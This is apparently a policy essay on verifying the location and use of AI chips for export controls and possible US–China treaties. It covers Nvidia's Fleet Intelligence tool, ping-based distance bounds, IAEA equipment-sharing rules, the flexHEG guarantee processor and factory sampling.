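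Nvidia also did not disclose when neoclouds must comply, which generations of chips the requirement covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. If the requirement covers Hopper, many neoclouds could comply without any chip signing anything, but if it leaves Hopper out, the tool won't hinder the smuggling of H100s.

Honest companies will probably cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would install the tool if that helped it get sales approved. A smuggler has no reason to install it on a stolen chip. The requirement therefore works mainly by revealing chips that someone must then investigate, such as one that Nvidia sold to a neocloud but that never enrols or suddenly stops reporting.

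### How signal delay limits distance

Before Nvidia released the tool, Reuters reported that it would estimate a chip's location partly from how long messages took to travel between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers. The estimate would identify the country, much as other internet location services do, according to TechInformed. Nvidia had not formally confirmed at the time that the software could locate a chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia now calls Fleet Intelligence a tool for verifying location, but its technical documentation does not explain the method. Version 1.5 added measurements of delay between the agent and the service, but their stated purpose is monitoring performance and troubleshooting.

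The Chip Security Act lists a stricter method, ping-based location verification, among its options. It works as follows:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and notes the time.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that it keeps inside itself, and sends back the result.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
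4. The server multiplies the round-trip time by the speed of the signal and divides by two. The chip cannot be farther away than the answer.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature prevents another computer near the server from answering in the chip's place.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 5 milliseconds:

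200 km per ms × 5 ms ÷ 2 = 500 km

The chip is therefore within about 500 km of the server. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there. A careful verifier would also allow for radio and laser links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. That raises the maximum distance to 750 km, which still excludes mainland China.

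A reply within five milliseconds would not show that the chip is still in Singapore, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur or part of Sumatra could reply just as quickly. Ruling out China may be enough under the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, but that is harder close to the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 140 km from the border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

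Extra delay can only make a chip look farther away. Indirect cable routes, network queues and the time the chip needs to sign all add delay, and each additional millisecond adds 100 km to the radius of the circle that could contain the chip. A smuggler therefore cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be near Singapore by slowing its replies. The server can send many challenges and keep only the fastest reply, which gives the smallest circle. With several servers, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap, which can be a much smaller area.

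A slow reply is far less informative. If the server in Singapore waits 40 milliseconds for a reply, the chip might be in China, or it might be across town on a congested line. The method can confirm that a chip is close enough, but a failure to confirm does not prove that anyone has moved it.

### What the method takes for granted

The location calculation is reliable only if the chip's signature is genuine. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify protecting the chip's private key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. They expect location checks will probably need chips with better tamper protection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says working prototypes already run on H100 chips, but a software update can't strengthen the physical protection around a key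 in a chip a customer already owns.

The location check also depends on the servers recording accurate times and being where their operator says they are. Anyone who controlled a server could make any chip pass by recording false times. If Nvidia runs the servers, the company that sells the chips also decides whether they have stayed in the right country. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by running some servers itself or hiring an independent operator.

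The chip must also be online. Trade associations have objected that many data centres deliberately keep their machines off the internet. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that those sites could use the bill's other options, such as audits. That answer is fair for an honest data centre, but a smuggler could also claim to be offline, so somebody would have to visit the site.

Fleet Intelligence's location check depends most on whether the chip signs the same reply that the server times. If the server times an ordinary message from the agent, and the chip signs its measurements separately once a day, the delay locates only the computer that answered. Nvidia's technical documentation does not describe any link between the timed message and the signed measurements. Without one, the tool would provide good evidence of a chip's identity but much weaker evidence of its location.

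### Twenty miles or fifty

Published estimates of the method's accuracy are hard to trace. Voltgrid News gives about 20 miles at best and attributes the figure to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but it took the figure from another outlet, Tech Times. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives about 50 miles and names no source. Neither explains how its estimate was made.

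A signal in fibre travels 20 miles (32 km) and back in 0.32 milliseconds, and 50 miles (80 km) and back in 0.8. For one server to locate a chip to within either distance, it must be closer to the chip than that distance, and the whole exchange, including the chip's signature, must finish within the corresponding time. The server could subtract an allowance for signing, but the result would no longer be guaranteed, because a device that signed faster than the allowance would seem closer than it was.

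The two estimates may not conflict, since one is a best case and the other may describe ordinary conditions. Either would be accurate enough to detect smuggling to China, even from Hanoi, but not to reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Server placement matters more than the difference between the estimates. A tool could be accurate to 20 miles in Singapore and useless in a country whose nearest server is 1,500 km away, so a single worldwide figure is of little use.

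### What a testable standard would measure

If Commerce decided to put numbers on "reliable verification", it could set limits on four things:

| Measure | What the standard would limit | Can an outsider test it on Fleet Intelligence today? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How far a chip can be from its approved site and still pass, region by region | Not properly, unless Nvidia discloses its location estimates and method |
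| Missed diversions | The share of moved chips that still pass | No |
| Reporting interval | The longest gap between signed replies, and the time allowed before someone must report silence | Yes, on the tester's own machines |
| Cost to defeat at scale | The least that an attacker would have to spend per chip to fool the check on thousands of chips | Only in part |

Accuracy is the simplest property to define. A tester could place chips at known sites and compare the tool's estimates with their actual locations. Judging by the H100 prototypes, researchers could also build their own delay check, but that would test the method, not Nvidia's version of it.

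**The rate of missed diversions** matters most to BIS, but nobody seems to have published it. A laboratory could measure it without sending anything to China, by treating one permitted country as forbidden and secretly moving chips there. If the laboratory moved 60 chips and the tool caught all 60, it could be 95 percent confident that the tool misses fewer than 5 percent. That result would hold only for the tricks the laboratory tried. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar gap in software that recognizes AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. The software has reached 95 percent accuracy with cooperative operators, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

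The standard would also have to limit false alarms, because a tool could catch every smuggled chip by flagging all chips. If the check wrongly flagged 1 percent of chips each month, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

The reporting interval is the one measure that outsiders can already test fairly well, because anyone with a supported chip can install the agent and watch how often it reports. By default, the agent sends health data every minute, updates its inventory every hour and runs attestation every 24 hours. But the operator can change the interval, and a missed report is useful only if somebody must act on it by a deadline.

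**The cost to defeat** has to be measured per chip, because smugglers move thousands of chips. Suppose one attack costs $5 million to develop and then works on any chip for free. Spread over 10,000 chips, it costs $500 each. Another attack that requires $5,000 of laboratory work per chip would cost $50 million for the same shipment. The estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips values them at $5 billion to $7 billion in total, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. At that value, an extra $500 per chip would hardly matter to a smuggler, but $5,000 might be a deterrent.

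The standard should also specify the type of attacker the check must stop. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups, and nation-states. A check that stops a dishonest reseller may be well worth having even if a foreign intelligence service could defeat it. Outside researchers can study the published agent and chips they own, but they cannot examine Nvidia's service without the company's permission. Nvidia could make much more of the tool testable by publishing its location method and letting an independent laboratory run the trial with hidden moves.

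## Equipment for checking a treaty: when the other side must trust the design

An independent laboratory's trial of Fleet Intelligence might satisfy BIS, which could choose the laboratory and penalize Nvidia for misleading it. A foreign government that distrusts BIS would need more. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, and each relied on devices in the other's data centres to report how much computing took place. Each government would have to believe that the devices in the other country report accurately, and that the ones in its own data centres do nothing else, such as copying its AI models or shutting down on command.

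Police using CALEA could test a wiretap by checking whether the target's calls arrived. No comparable test shows that a device lacks a hidden function, because the function may stay idle until someone triggers it. A regulator that discovers a fault later can refuse the next licence, but a rival state can only protest, retaliate or leave the treaty, so it has more reason to examine the design before relying on it.

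### China's questions to Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and asked for supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

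The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the questions may have been partly industrial policy. But Nvidia had no good way to prove its denial. The design is proprietary, so a Chinese engineer who doubted the company's documents would have to search the chip itself, and the H100, a related Nvidia chip, has 80 billion transistors.

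Proving that the H20 was clean would not have removed every objection. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote shutdown and location locks, because these features give a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, control over infrastructure that others depend on. Even a location check that works perfectly would help enforce US export controls against China. Under a treaty, China would at least get similar information about American data centres in return.

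### How the IAEA approves shared equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons, and it has decades of experience with equipment installed in the states it is checking. In 2009 it had 1,133 video cameras in place and verified about 28,000 seals, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011). Member states help develop the equipment. The agency defines what it needs, tests whether the result is reliable, meets the specification and suits inspectors, and follows a formal procedure to authorize equipment and software for routine use. Others can therefore do much of the engineering, but the agency, which uses the data, decides whether the device is good enough.

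The rules are stricter when the agency shares equipment with the plant's operator or government, which can save money and reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, set out the main conditions:

- Besides the analysis it does when authorizing an instrument, the agency must look for vulnerabilities in the system as the two parties will actually use it.
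- The equipment stays under seal, and the other party cannot open it unless the IAEA is present.
- The IAEA approves and installs every upgrade and software patch.
- The operator declares how much material it has before it sees the measurements. Otherwise it could adjust its declaration to take advantage of measurement errors.

The analysis assumes an attacker that has a national government's resources, knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, probably has a copy to practise on, and can exactly counterfeit any enclosure it damages. Tolk and Zendel acknowledged that partners often ask why the agency does not trust them. They answered that such trust would often let partners alter the equipment or the data, so unless the agency's head directs otherwise, "the partner must be viewed as a potential adversary".

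By these standards, Fleet Intelligence would be poor treaty equipment, because the operator controls the server and sees the results. Tolk and Zendel also warned that adding authentication to a finished design has proved expensive and may be impossible, which is a problem for any tool that began as maintenance software. Their rule about withholding measurements would matter for chips too. If a government can see the estimates from a location check that is accurate to 50 miles, it can learn how far it can move chips unnoticed.

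### Devices that host and inspector build together

The IAEA's approach works when the host can accept a sealed box that the inspector controls, which is much harder around nuclear warheads. An inspector may want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead before the host dismantles it, but radiation measurements detailed enough to show this could also reveal how the warhead works. The inspector may suspect that a detector built by the host approves every container, while the host may suspect that one built by the inspector secretly records the measurements.

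In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began working on this problem together. Their device, called an information barrier, measures the radiation and shows only a green or red light. Specialists from both countries designed it and kept it simple so that each side could understand every part.

Even when both sides design the equipment together, someone could still alter a particular unit. One remedy is for the host to build a batch of identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The host cannot rig a few units without risking discovery, and it can keep the devices that have measured a warhead so that any information stored in them does not leave with the inspector.

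An AI chip is far too complicated for this treatment, and its maker would be unlikely to publish the design. A treaty would need a smaller device to do the checking.

### FlexHEG: a small processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose such a device, which they call flexHEG. Each AI chip, or a small group of chips, would sit in a secure enclosure with an auxiliary "guarantee processor". To check a limit on training, it would work roughly as follows:

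1. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out.
2. It counts the computing the chip does and exchanges authenticated messages with the processors on other chips, to get a total for the whole training run.
3. It signs a statement that the model took less than an agreed amount of computing. The statement does not reveal the exact amount or anything else about the model.
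4. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing key. It can also blow fuses that ruin the AI chip.

The circuit in the fourth step is separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which partly addresses the fear of a kill switch. But states could configure the guarantee processor to enforce rules, for example by blocking the chip unless it installs a firmware update every three months. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to the rules could require signatures from several states. China might prefer that to a switch controlled by Washington, but other governments could still restrict its computers. A version that only reports would be easier to accept.

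Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal for monitoring AI training, likewise recommends security features that a verifier can understand without trusting the chip's designer. If the design were secret, outsiders would have to rely on the designer's word, as with Clipper.

An open design does not show that a finished chip matches it, and the enclosure makes that harder to check. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), which presents a way for users to examine chips themselves, notes that makers of secure hardware usually prioritize tamper resistance over ease of inspection. It gives the example of memory cards sold under the same brand and capacity that contained many different chips. A government cannot open every sealed AI chip in use without destroying the protection it relies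 on.

States would therefore have to do much of their checking in the factory. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends cameras and resident representatives from each bloc, and manufacturing equipment locked to the approved design. A party other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Customers would receive randomly assigned devices, so an attacker could not arrange to buy a compromised batch. Inspectors would also take about one finished device in 1,000 for detailed imaging and attempted break-ins. If an attacker had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be

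1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10 percent, and with 5,000 it rises above 99 percent. These figures assume that the examiners recognize every compromised device they receive, which is optimistic if the alteration is subtle. Sampling suits a limit on large training runs, because a violator needs many chips. It offers little protection against theft of a powerful model, because compromising one device may be enough to steal it.

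Once the devices were in use, states would keep a registry and visit data centres at random to check that each device was still with its registered owner and showed no signs of tampering. They would also inspect chip factories for unregistered production. Rivals would have to grant each other a great deal of access, even if the code were open source.

### How close the technology is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's April 2026 survey, rated 20 mechanisms and found that most of those best suited to a treaty are the least developed. Physical inspection is the main exception.

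| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centres | Deployable now |
| Registry of chips | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term in software; needs research in hardware with strong tamper resistance |
| Remote attestation | Near-term using commercial security features; needs research to withstand a state |
| FlexHEG reports about training | Needs research |
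| Training runs that require several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

These are one researcher's judgments from published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in private. But flexHEG's own developers also expected a long wait for the best version. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that if chipmakers built flexHEG into their chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, including one to four years for design changes and the rest for replacing the old chips.

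Adding parts to existing chips would be faster. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one such version in under two years. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but this covers only a small part of the full system. Petrie and colleagues expected AI systems to help write and check the verification software, so that part may go faster than older estimates suggest. Factories would still have to make the hardware, and states would have to agree on it.

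*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include on-chip verification mechanisms. In the regime the paper describes, chip mechanisms are used alongside inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. If doubts remain, the operator switches the hardware off and inspectors confirm that it stays off. A treaty could therefore start with an imperfect device if it allowed more intrusive visits. However, the analysis leaves out objections about sovereignty, which may determine whether a government admits the inspectors.

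Even a perfect device reports only on the chips that carry it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

### Evidence of tampering instead of perfect protection

Ansari argues that treaty hardware does not have to be unbreakable. A state with a specialized laboratory can probably defeat the protections on a single chip by editing its circuits or probing it for keys, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. The hardware should therefore be designed so that an attack leaves evidence inspectors can find later, an approach Ansari compares to the IAEA's.

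Petrie and Aarne make a similar distinction. They argue that evidence of tampering is enough if the chip only has to report what it has done and nobody could secretly tamper with many devices. If a state wants a guarantee about future behaviour, the chip has to disable itself if it is tampered with, because an owner who has decided to break the treaty openly won't care about leaving evidence.

This is a sensible standard for a treaty, and it makes the engineering easier, since seals and cameras already exist. But Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken. Evidence is also useful only if someone looks for it, so the treaty would have to treat a refused inspection as seriously as a broken seal. A backdoor added during design or manufacture leaves no sign of tampering, because the device arrives with its enclosure intact. Ansari considers this the more serious threat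 from states. Accepting weaker physical protection would therefore make design review and factory inspections more important.

### A shared result with an open reference design

A treaty could avoid imposing a single design. The parties would agree on the required result, such as a signed statement that no training run exceeded a set size, and publish a reference design that achieves it. Manufacturers could then use that design or build an equivalent that passed a joint inspection. This would resemble CALEA's safe harbor but add a test of finished equipment, which CALEA lacked.

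The main attraction is that neither China nor the United States would have to buy the other's security processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also suggests putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc, built to the same specification. If their outputs disagree, the device locks. A backdoor in one processor could not produce a false report unless the other gave the same answer. The second processor might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost, which would probably be acceptable under a treaty. But either bloc could disable the device by making its own processor disagree, so the arrangement is better at preventing false reports than at protecting the owner from a shutdown.

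Equivalent designs are hard to check because inspectors can test only part of the required result from outside. They can run training jobs of known size and see whether the device reports them correctly. This doesn't show that the device does nothing else, so they also have to examine the design and samples of the hardware. Each equivalent needs its own examination and gives a designer a new chance to hide something. That fear has a precedent, since many people suspect that the NSA deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers.

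Manufacturers should therefore have more freedom to vary some parts of the design than others. They could keep the AI chip, its cooling and most of its connections proprietary, as long as the guarantee processor could measure the chip's work reliably. Equivalent guarantee processors seem feasible if their designs are open, because reviewers can check logic and software that others wrote. The enclosure is less suited to alternative designs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that physical defences are much harder to verify formally, and favours close collaboration on a new design.

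Joint inspection also needs a rule for disagreements. If either government can reject an equivalent design without giving reasons, it can use caution as a pretext to keep a competitor's product off the market. But if it must first prove that a backdoor exists, a well-hidden one will pass. Each side could therefore keep a veto over equivalents, as long as any manufacturer could still use the reference design, subject to the same factory checks and samples. The parties would also need a way to withdraw the reference design quickly if someone found a flaw in it.

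A strong design bar in US law could block this arrangement. If Congress barred BIS from requiring a specific design under any statute, BIS could not order chipmakers to install an enclosure that the United States had promised China it would use, unless Congress made an exception for designs adopted under an international agreement. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act contains no design bar, but its confidentiality rule could be an obstacle, since Chinese reviewers would want to see the technical details that American companies give BIS in confidence.
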